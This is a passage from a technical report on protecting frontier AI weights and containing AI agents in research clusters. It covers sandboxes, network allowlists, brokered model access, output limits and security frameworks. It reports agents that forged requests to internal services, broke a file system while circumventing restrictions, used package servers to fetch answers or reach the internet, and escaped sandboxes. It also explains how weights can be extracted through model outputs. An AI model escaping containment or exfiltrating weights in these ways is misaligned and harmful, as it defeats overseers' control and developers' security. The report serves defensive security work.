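| MaLV-OS | A virtual machine with GPU passthrough | Two GPU machines | Several kinds of model training | 13% average overhead |
| GPU-Virt-Bench | Sharing through HAMi | One NVIDIA A100 | Starting one GPU operation | 15.3 microseconds, up from 4.2 |
| GPU-Virt-Bench | Sharing through FCSP | One NVIDIA A100 | Starting one GPU operation | 8.7 microseconds, up from 4.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | The CITADEL++ sandbox | 12 virtual processors, no GPU | Fine-tuning a 12-layer language model | 3.6% overhead |
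| Chen and colleagues | The CITADEL++ sandbox | 12 virtual processors, no GPU | Training a 3-layer network on images of digits | 44.3% overhead |

Earlier studies had found almost no overhead from passthrough. MaLV-OS found more overhead with recent models and faster GPUs, and it grew with the number of GPUs. Workloads that prepared a lot of data on the processor slowed down the most. If the 13% average applied to a 60-day training run, the run would take almost 68 days. That slowdown is much harder to accept for a run whose code the developer has reviewed carefully than for a two-hour evaluation that installs strangers' packages.

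HAMi adds about 11 microseconds to the start of each GPU operation. The delay hardly matters for an operation that lasts a millisecond, but it is longer than an operation that lasts ten microseconds. Inference may slow down more than training, because generating text for one user involves many short operations. Both sharing programs passed the benchmark's memory-isolation test with four jobs running at once, but this is little evidence that the isolation would hold against code written to break it.

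The CITADEL++ sandbox took between 1.9% and 56.2% of total time, depending on the model and the number of examples per step. The share was smaller for larger models because they spend more of their time calculating and less starting up and passing results. For a six-layer image model, the share rose from 8.8% to 18.0% as the number of examples per step rose from 64 to 1,024. A GPU speeds up the calculations much more than the copying, so the sandbox would probably take a larger share on a GPU machine. The tests used small models and at most one GPU, so they don't show how much overhead the design would add to a frontier training run.

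Stronger isolation also reduces how many sandboxes fit on a machine. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, or at least 800 small virtual machines. Neither number is a hard limit, but the fourfold difference may explain why DeepSeek, which creates about three million sandboxes a day in one part of its cluster, doesn't give every task its own virtual machine. It uses small virtual machines for security-sensitive tasks and runs quick calculations in containers that it reuses after a "best-effort cleanup". Reusing containers is efficient, but a file or process that the cleanup misses could affect the next task.

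These measurements leave out engineers' time. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was a general description, not a measurement, but for a company racing to train new models, the delays may matter more than a few percent of computing time.

### Network limits and services that become exits

A job with its own kernel can still copy weights to the internet if its network access allows it, so a sandbox should also limit network connections. Administrators should enforce these limits outside the job, where its code can't change them. For example, Google Cloud recommends a network rule that blocks sandboxed containers from the metadata service when a cluster on its Kubernetes service uses the identity federation feature.

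DeepSeek has separated its machines by how far it trusts the code on them. The programs that manage training run on trusted GPU servers, while commands written by AI agents mostly run in sandboxes on machines without GPUs. The two groups can communicate only through one service, which forwards commands and results. An agent that escapes from one of these sandboxes doesn't land on a machine with a model in its memory, and the sandbox doesn't need a GPU driver. This works because an agent usually needs only an ordinary computer to write and test software, but it doesn't work for research code that trains a model, which needs a GPU.

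Each DeepSeek sandbox also has an allowlist of network addresses. One task may be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript packages, and the training software can change the list when the task moves to a new stage. Because the kernel outside the container enforces these rules, an agent with administrator rights inside its container can't simply switch them off.

Even so, agents used permitted services to get material that their tasks were supposed to exclude. They scanned the network for package mirrors, which are local copies of public software collections. Some used a package service to get code from GitHub that already solved their task, and others installed newer releases that contained the missing feature. The allowlist worked correctly, because connections to the package service were meant to be allowed.

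OpenAI's package server caused a more serious version of this problem in 2026, because agents could use it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Administrators who add a service to an allowlist have to consider everything it can contact and store. An offline mirror of approved packages avoids much of the problem, but researchers who have to wait for a missing package may ask for exceptions.

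### How well isolation holds against unknown flaws

Administrators can patch known flaws, but code that finds a new flaw can exploit it before a patch exists. Until recently, finding one usually required a skilled person. AI agents can now search for flaws during an ordinary training run, and they may do so because escaping the sandbox would help them complete the task.

DeepSeek's agents looked through the platform's files and logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests to its internal services. After DeepSeek restricted their access, one agent damaged a file system while trying to get around the restrictions, forcing the file system to shut down. Agents can also come across flaws without looking for them. One triggered a kernel bug while searching through files and crashed the machine's kernel. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls address only part of the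 problem. They measure the platform's speed and memory use but not how often agents escape.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a misconfiguration gave a research model limited internet access, and resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The models now work in virtual-machine sandboxes with stored copies of web content, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* and Kitson's (2026) *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. When OpenAI told its strongest models to attack these defences, they found flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines, and OpenAI sent fixes to Linux, gVisor, Kata Containers and other projects.

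METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, which they reported in October, after training had resumed. OpenAI had already upgraded its security after the July attack on Hugging Face, but the upgrades were insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI now states that its monitoring catches every attempt to bypass security, but it can count only the attempts it knows about. The company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

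The number of attempts matters as much as the strength of the sandbox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping during a task. If 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one escapes, and it may be able to tell the others how. A second boundary helps a great deal if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first, but less if both depend on Linux or on the same hardware.

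Sandboxes are still worth having, because a careless script or a simple malicious package won't break out of one, and failed attempts may alert the security team. But a developer that runs capable agents should expect an escape eventually and decide in advance what escaped code could reach. Machines that run untrusted code shouldn't hold frontier weights or broad credentials, or have a fast connection to the internet. Much less is lost if the code escapes into a neighbouring sandbox full of test files.

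This separation is impossible when the untrusted code has to work on the weights directly, as in an experiment that changes the model's internal calculations. The code and the weights then share a sandbox, so network rules and output checks have to provide most of the protection.

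## Letting research jobs use a model without loading its weights

Many jobs load a model's weights only to get outputs from the model. With brokered inference, a job instead sends its requests to a service that holds the weights and returns only the outputs. The job doesn't need permission to read the checkpoint, and a malicious package running in the job can't copy the weights from its memory. Most evaluations in METR's Hawk already work roughly this way, sending requests to models through a proxy.

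### How a request passes through a broker

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a new model writes insecure code. The job can run on an ordinary machine without a GPU, and each request goes through these steps:

1. The job proves its identity to the broker and sends a request that names the model and the operation, such as generating text, along with the prompts.
2. The broker checks whether the researcher may use that model and whether policy allows that operation for this class of job.
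3. The broker forwards the request to GPU machines that hold the weights. The job has no login on those machines and no network route to them.
4. The machines run the model.
5. The broker removes any output that the policy doesn't permit, records the request and returns the rest.

If the second step checked the broker's own permissions instead of the researcher's, the broker would be a confused deputy. The developer must also remove the job's permission to read the checkpoint from storage, or malicious code can bypass the broker and open the file.

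A broker also lets a developer log everything the model produces. Developers can't guarantee complete logs when researchers run the model from their own scripts, according to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (October 2025). Its author, an outsider, guesses that 90% of researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do so with scripts on machines that can access the weights. If that is even roughly right, most of these researchers could copy weights they may not need to hold.

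### What different research needs

Whether a broker can replace direct access depends on what the research requires from the model. Some research requires activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt.

| What the job needs | Example | Can a broker provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Testing whether a model can find software flaws | Yes, with an ordinary inference service |
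| Token probabilities | Measuring how confident a model is in the correct answer | Yes, preferably only for tokens the researcher names |
| Activations | Finding where a model represents a fact | Yes, though the service needs special software |
| Gradients | Tracing which internal values affected an answer | Yes for selected values |
| Fine-tuning | Trying a new reinforcement learning method | Mostly |
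| Changes to the model's code | Designing a new architecture or faster GPU code | Usually not, but a smaller model may do instead |

A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so a broker that returned one would have to send about as much data as the checkpoint contains. Fine-tuning doesn't require this, because the broker can calculate and apply the gradient without returning it.

Redwood Research argues that most machine-learning research at frontier companies could be done without direct access to dangerous weights. Reinforcement learning research could use a broker. Pre-training research mostly involves small models, and engineers who make models run faster can usually work with an early checkpoint that isn't very capable.

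### Experiments on a hosted model's activations

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study activations remotely. It runs experiments written with NNsight, a Python library, on large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a national computing centre in Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an experiment that forces three internal values of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high level. The model then produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Before anything runs, NNsight records the researcher's code as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points in the model where they apply. It sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model's calculation, runs it and returns only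 the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph changes one run without altering the loaded model, so many researchers can share a single copy. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, instead let researchers attach arbitrary code to a hosted model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

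They also measured NDIF's speed at activation patching, a standard technique in which a researcher replaces some activations and sees how the answer changes. They tested models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own GPU machine, the time to load a model grew almost in proportion to its size, whereas NDIF had already loaded it. The patching itself took longer on NDIF for small models because of a roughly constant communication delay, but NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

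A comparison with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers, suggests that returning less data can also save time. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then sends them back. It matched NDIF on ordinary inference but was much slower at activation patching, because NDIF edited the activations and calculated the score on the server, so it only had to send back the score.

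NDIF doesn't host proprietary models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to use their approach while keeping weights secret, but they didn't test this, and some of NDIF's protections would need strengthening. NDIF gives users a copy of the model's parameters, which prevents them from damaging the shared model but not necessarily from reading the values. It also relies on Hugging Face to control access, because users have to download a description of the model from there and the model's provider decides who may do so. A developer with frontier weights would want the broker itself to check each request.

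### Fine-tuning through Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes the AI company's fine-tuning service of the same name, which supports open-weight models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. The researcher's script runs on a machine without a GPU and controls the training through a few operations that calculate gradients from the data, use them to update the model, generate text, and save and load the results.

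Tinker trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the base model unchanged. This method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), lets the service train adapters for many users on one copy of the base model. Thinking Machines believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in many important cases, especially in reinforcement learning. Redwood Research thinks a similar interface could support full fine-tuning, but users could not share a training run as efficiently.

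Researchers often want to invent their own loss function, the formula that scores how badly the model did. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how they can do this without sending any code to the service. The service first returns the log-probabilities of the relevant tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. The researcher's machine calculates the loss, L, and how much L would change with each log-probability, ℓᵢ. It sends back only those rates of change, gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights, θ, is

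∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ × ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ

The researcher's machine can calculate every gᵢ without the weights, and the service can calculate the rest without access to the loss function. The result is exact, but because of the extra pass through the model, the method takes 1.5 times as much computation and up to three times as long.

Sharing machines also affects speed. Tinker trains in cycles of about ten seconds, according to a demonstration script from Thinking Machines. A script that sends the two requests for a training step together takes one cycle per step, while one that waits for each reply before sending the next request can take three, according to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood*. Over 1,000 steps, the first script would take just under three hours and the second about eight. Response times also vary with how busy the service is.

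Researchers have used Tinker for substantial projects. At its launch, Thinking Machines listed a Princeton group that trained theorem provers and a Stanford group that fine-tuned a model for chemistry. Redwood Research used it for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Redwood got early access in exchange for reporting bugs and letting Thinking Machines use its name in the announcement, so its favourable view isn't entirely independent. Redwood doesn't know whether a service like Tinker would use more or less computation overall than direct fine-tuning.

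A developer could build something similar for its own staff. Moritz and Griggs describe SkyRL tx, which has a web server for requests, a database that queues them, an engine that batches work from different users, and workers that run the model. Tinker lets users download the adapters they train, which would need more thought for a frontier model. The developer could instead keep the adapters on the service and let researchers use them there.

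### Illustration: how much data each output carries

The following figures are invented but realistic. A checkpoint is one terabyte, and copying it directly over a ten-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes. A broker's users generate ten million tokens a day from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each layer's activations contain 10,000 two-byte numbers per token.

| What the broker returns | Bytes per token | Data per day | Time to send one terabyte |
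|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 40 megabytes | 25,000 days |
| The 20 likeliest tokens and their probabilities | 120 | 1.2 gigabytes | 833 days |
| Activations from one layer | 20,000 | 200 gigabytes | 5 days |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 200,000 | 2 terabytes | 12 hours |

The volume of output matters even though a terabyte of text or probabilities isn't a copy of the model. An attacker who takes over the service, or finds a way to make it put weights into its replies, could send the weights out through the permitted outputs. The type of output matters as much as having a broker, because the theft would take about 68 years if the broker returns only text at this rate, but could finish overnight if it returns full probabilities.

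A volume limit can make the larger outputs safer. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a terabyte of weights takes 1,000 days. But if the limit applies to each job, an attacker who runs 100 jobs at once needs only ten days, so the broker should also limit the total for each researcher and each model. The limits need a margin too, because an attacker willing to accept a slightly worse model might cut the volume to a quarter by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4.

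These limits hinder researchers less if the broker can do some of the analysis itself. For example, it can calculate the average probability of the correct answer across a million questions and return only that average, without the million individual probabilities.

### What outputs reveal about the model

Some outputs reveal weights even when the service works correctly. In the last step of a language model, a matrix W converts an internal vector of h numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If g(p) is the vector for prompt p, the scores are W·g(p). With the invented numbers above, h is 10,000, so the 100,000 scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough full sets of scores can work out h and recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

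Carlini and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The public service returned only a few scores, but the researchers could reconstruct the rest from those. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

The attack didn't recover the rest of either model. In the illustration, W would take up two gigabytes, or 0.2% of the checkpoint. Carlini and colleagues treated a service that returns every score as an artificial starting case, but an internal research broker might well return them all, which could expose a developer's own staff access to a problem it had already fixed for customers.

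Access to activations can reveal much more. Most of a model's weights are in matrices that convert one set of activations into another. NNsight lets researchers set a layer's input and read its output, and enough of these pairs determine the matrix between them. On a frontier model, a broker that allowed both operations without restriction could let a patient user reconstruct much of the model layer by layer. The user would have to collect outputs about as large in total as the matrices, so a volume limit would slow this down too.

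### Matching access to risks

RUSI, a British defence think tank, has tried to match types of access with the risks they create. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers outside evaluators who test closed models, and distinguishes three levels of access. Evaluators with black-box access see only outputs and basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune. White-box access includes the weights.

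Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. These are the ratings most relevant to a broker:

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
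| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Queries get a medium rating for theft partly because of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. A volume limit based on the size of the checkpoint does little to prevent this, because useful training data takes up so little space. At ten million tokens a day, a broker's users would collect 3.65 billion tokens in a year, which is plenty for training but only about 15 gigabytes of text. A developer would have to look for suspicious patterns of queries, which Hurel and colleagues also recommend.

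The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from measurements. Google supported the project. The categories are also too broad for designing a broker. Reading activations and reading weights share one row, although a broker can provide activations while withholding the weights. The medium rating for theft through the computers running the model seems low, since an intruder who controls one of them may be able to copy the weights from memory.

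### A service that holds all the weights

The most obvious objection to a broker is that it concentrates risk. It can always read the weights, which is the kind of standing privilege that short-lived job credentials are meant to remove. An intruder who takes it over might get every model it serves, as well as researchers' prompts and results. OpenAI's package server and the vulnerable MLflow servers showed how much an attacker can gain from a service that many jobs rely on.

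Redwood Research accepts that researchers might hack the broker's servers but thinks defending those servers is "wildly easier" than preventing people with direct access to the weights from misusing them. This seems right if the broker, unlike most research jobs, runs a small amount of reviewed code that few people can change.

A broker can still contain complicated software. NDIF, for example, uses Ray to pass requests between its machines. Ray runs any code it receives, so a developer that copied this design would have to keep research jobs off the network between those machines. The developer could also run two brokers, one that handles only text and serves most jobs, and a more restricted one for activations and fine-tuning. A flaw in the second, more complicated broker then wouldn't expose models that only the text broker holds.

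How much user code a broker accepts makes a large difference. Tinker keeps the loss function on the researcher's machine, so the service never has to run it. NNsight's 2024 design sends a graph of operations, which is easier to check than a program. The November 2026 release of *nnsight* lets researchers write ordinary Python, and NDIF's documentation includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs. A whitelist is useful but hard to get right, because an approved module may offer an indirect way to do something forbidden.

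A broker that ran any Python it received would be much like Kinetic, which doesn't restrict or monitor authorized users' code. The developer would have to sandbox that code and, if the code worked directly on the model, rely mainly on the limits on outputs.

Even a broker that works perfectly can carry out harmful requests. Redwood Research worries that researchers could secretly fine-tune a model to behave badly, using training data that looks harmless to the broker's monitors. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect this. The broker at least keeps a record of the training data and the resulting adapter, which investigators may not have if the researcher used a private script.

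### Research that still needs the weights

Redwood Research identifies interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as the main field that needs detailed access to frontier weights. NNsight suggests that a broker could support much of this work. Researchers can remotely read and edit activations, calculate gradients for them, and train a small extra model on them. With the invented numbers above, the activations from one layer for a billion tokens would fill 20 terabytes, so it is better to train the extra model beside the original and return only the result than to transfer the activations.

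Some interpretability researchers study the weights themselves, for example by comparing the matrices of two checkpoints. A broker could run an approved comparison, but a researcher who is still working out what to look for may need to try dozens of unusual calculations. Research on storing weights with fewer bits may also need the final model, because it tests how that particular model behaves after its weights are rounded.

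The training run that produces a frontier model also has to hold the model's weights in memory. Engineers can test most changes to the training code on smaller models, but the full-sized run eventually has to execute that code. For that run, code review by a second person and strict network limits are more useful than a broker.

Exposure would fall even if only some jobs used a broker. In the earlier illustration, 200 of a cluster's 4,000 daily jobs needed frontier weights, and their scoped credentials were valid for a total of 800 hours a day. If 160 of those jobs could use a broker, the credentials for the remaining 40 would be valid for a total of 160 hours. A malicious package that ran in ten random jobs would have about a 10% chance of running in at least one that could read the weights, down from 40%. The security team could also examine those 40 jobs much more closely.

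## What expert frameworks and AI developers recommend and report

Security experts have tried to specify which protections a frontier developer needs, and some developers have described the ones they use. The experts' frameworks are based on interviews and workshops, so they reflect informed opinion, some of it from people who know of attacks that never became public. The developers know their own systems in detail, but they choose what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely check it.

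### How RAND set its security levels

Much of the later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), a US research organization. RAND reviewed published sources and interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in senior security jobs. The others included government security specialists, people from the security industry and experts on insider threats.

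RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for attacks that weren't public. The list covers much of what happened in the incidents described earlier, such as using exposed credentials and expanding access from one system to the next. One of RAND's examples is the first ShadowRay campaign.

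The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. The third class combines criminal groups with employees who misuse their access, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. Each of RAND's five security levels should stop the corresponding class of attacker. RAND generally adds a protective measure at the lowest level where the corresponding attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters.

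The scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about levels 1 and 2, but some thought level 3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most, so the framework is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding what to fix first.

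The classes also describe human attackers. An AI agent in a research job has an insider's access. By 2026, some agents could also find new software flaws, an ability RAND associated mainly with well-resourced groups. A developer that runs such agents may need some of the higher-level protections even if it doesn't expect a foreign government to attack it.

### Who and what may read the weights

The levels are cumulative. The table gives the requirements that bear most directly on research jobs.

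| Level | Attackers it should stop | People with access | Storage of the weights | Code that touches the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with access logged | Mainly ordinary cloud servers | General checks on software |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees, including whole development teams | Servers only, with controls on copies or regular searches for them | Access requires a hardware security key and leaves a record |
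| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access in an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Approved interfaces, with as little outside code as possible |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Stricter vetting and monitoring of staff | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on total output | Audited, signed code, where confidential computing is available |
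| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights | Narrow functions for inference and fine-tuning, enforced by that hardware |

The largest change for researchers comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, everyone on a development team may read the weights, so a job that opens a checkpoint in a mounted folder could be acceptable. But level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At level 3, even authorized users lose direct read access, because anyone who has it can easily copy the weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows don't meet this requirement, including popular debugging and interpretability software.

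Level 3 also replaces people's standing privileges with permissions they must renew periodically. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a key executive.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces ease this tradeoff, because researchers who can work through a restricted service don't need direct access to the weights.

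Even if only twenty people have access, they could launch thousands of jobs, each running packages written by strangers. RAND partly addresses this by requiring any code that accesses the weights to offer only simple functions and rely on very little outside software. At level 4, it expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. RAND doesn't explicitly ask for a separate identity for each job. The nearest requirement, at level 2, is for the security team to track which people, services and processes have access to each resource.

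### Working with weights at level 3

RAND proposes three ways for researchers to use weights they can't read directly. One is a reviewed service, much like the brokers described earlier. For ordinary inference, it accepts text and returns tokens or their scores. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers send the vectors that represent the text and receive the final layer's output. They can then send gradients for that layer and receive gradients for the inputs, without seeing the weights.

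RAND warns that a service can leak weights without copying a file. If a function returns one chosen weight per call, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. An engineer could also extract weights from a service that runs any loss function it is given and returns the result. A security team therefore has to consider what someone could learn from many requests combined.

Another option is to let researchers run any code in a secure environment that releases very little data. This suits exploratory work that fixed services weren't designed for. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which would be 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. One of its examples, a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, would release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, well within that limit.

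RAND's other example sets a much looser limit of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A thief using one account would need about 83 years to copy a terabyte, but all 50 accounts could release 600 gigabytes in a year. If the weights were rounded from 16 bits to 4, the 50 accounts could release a complete copy in five months. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the time to two months or less.

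These numbers are illustrative, and an attacker is unlikely to control every account for months without anyone noticing. At level 4, RAND closes this gap with a single limit across all connections, enforced in hardware, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and place little burden on legitimate users, while others expected them to fail and severely harm normal work.

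The last option is an isolated room or network where researchers can do anything they like with the weights. The machines have no outside connections, and guards or other controls keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND expects this option to cost more and to be harder to expand.

At level 5, RAND would put training and at least part of research in a completely isolated network. It judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, partly because the specialized hardware for serving models didn't exist.

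### Later work on research secrets and level 5

RAND extended its method to the ideas behind AI systems, such as a better training algorithm, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts. It lists 44 ways to steal such ideas and defines five levels of protection that add to those for weights.

Limits on output do little to protect an idea, because someone can describe a valuable training trick in a few sentences. A job's permission to read the company's code may therefore deserve nearly as much attention as its permission to read weights. An AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase adds to the problem, because it could act as another confused deputy and reveal restricted work to an employee who has no right to see it.

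Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, at their level 3, administrators get short-lived, scoped credentials, each tied to a stated reason. They also recommend assembling the sensitive parts of a program only when a particular job needs them, then removing or restricting the result. This comes closer to a separate set of permissions for each job than anything in the 2024 framework. A cluster that worked this way would have fewer complete copies of its most valuable code for the next job or an intruder to find.

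Other experts have concentrated on security level 5, the hardest to reach. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a detailed standard whose first revision came out in May, covers work that developers must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Starting with this work makes sense because a developer can change a job's permissions in an afternoon but can't quickly rebuild a data centre around an isolated network. Most research jobs would still benefit sooner from better permissions.

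### Duties in California and Europe

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law leaves the choice of measures to the company and doesn't cap the number of people or jobs with access, so two developers could comply with very different rules.

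The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal that covers insider threats. The chapter lists measures such as keeping a register of every place that stores weights, limiting access to the people and software that need it, and having security staff review the interfaces. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

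The reference to software matters for research jobs because authorizing a researcher to read the weights doesn't determine which of that researcher's programs should be able to read them. Under the EU's wording, a developer would have to decide both.

### What developers have disclosed

Among these disclosures, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives the fullest account of an AI developer's research permissions. OpenAI ran its research on Microsoft's cloud and used Kubernetes to manage jobs. It blocked all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. It ran some higher-risk tasks in gVisor and stored passwords and keys in a service that released them only to authorized users and workloads.

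Researchers at OpenAI requested permissions through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage containing weights needed approval from several people and expired after a set time. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to people who might otherwise have asked for a broad one, and humans checked the suggestions. This was sensible because one cause of excess permission is that researchers often don't know which narrow role would be enough.

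These are good controls, and several match RAND's recommendations. But OpenAI doesn't explain whether a researcher's temporary permission to read weights passed to every job that person ran. If it did, a malicious package in one of those jobs could have read the weights as soon as colleagues approved the researcher's access. OpenAI also wrote that it sometimes had to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but didn't say how many.

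Two years later, agents in OpenAI's research environment got around its network limits through a package server. The 2024 description may have been accurate when it was written, since OpenAI may have changed its systems in the meantime. But the incident shows that even an accurate description can be too reassuring, because agents can get out through an approved service.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs untrusted or model-written code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. The second category is included because malicious text can exploit a program that isn't meant to execute it. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It designed the new network controls so that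 one compromised job or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

The table compares the two accounts. "Implied" means that OpenAI describes something that would normally depend on the control without describing the control itself.

| Control | OpenAI, June 2024 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each job | Implied at most: some secrets are available only to authorized workloads | Absent |
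| Sandboxes | Stated, for some higher-risk tasks | Stated, for all workloads that run untrusted or model-written code |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Stated: blocked unless approved | Stated, with protection against a single compromised service |
| Brokered access to models | Absent | Absent |
| Expiring permissions | Stated, for sensitive resources | Implied by the reduction in standing privileges |
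| Several approvals to reach weights | Stated | Absent |

A control may exist even if a public statement doesn't mention it, and the August account was mainly about containing AI agents. But the gaps concern the two remedies that most directly limit what a job inherits, and a stronger sandbox doesn't remove the job's permissions.

The new monitoring may help with what remains. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If a breach of a critical boundary is likely, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This would be much faster than the response in July, when about five and a half hours passed between an alert and the first steps to stop the runs responsible. It would still be too slow to prevent a theft over a fast link, so outgoing connections have to be slow enough for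 staff to intervene before a theft is complete.

OpenAI's second pause, after a research model got internet access in September, showed that the August rules were not yet reliable in practice.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that the protections for its third safety level required two people to authorize access to model weights. It also limited the rate at which data could leave the environments that held the weights, the same idea as RAND's output limits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links a model's capabilities to recommended security levels that broadly follow RAND's. The framework shows how strong an attacker the company plans for, but gives much less detail about how a research job would get its permissions.

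In August 2026, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if that is right, those guardrails don't address dishonest employees or malicious packages.

### What tighter access costs

The main objection to all these controls is that they slow research. Researchers may have to wait for approval, find that a useful package is blocked, or spend a day moving an experiment into a new environment. A company may fall behind a competitor that accepts more risk. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. At the 2025 workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that supporters of strict security and people worried about its expense mostly agreed that security was needed and that strict security was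 expensive. They disagreed about whether protecting a given secret was worth the disruption.

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face disrupted its own research. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

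In mid-August, after the two weeks had ended, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers, or roughly 200 more GPUs for a workload that needs 1,000 for inference.

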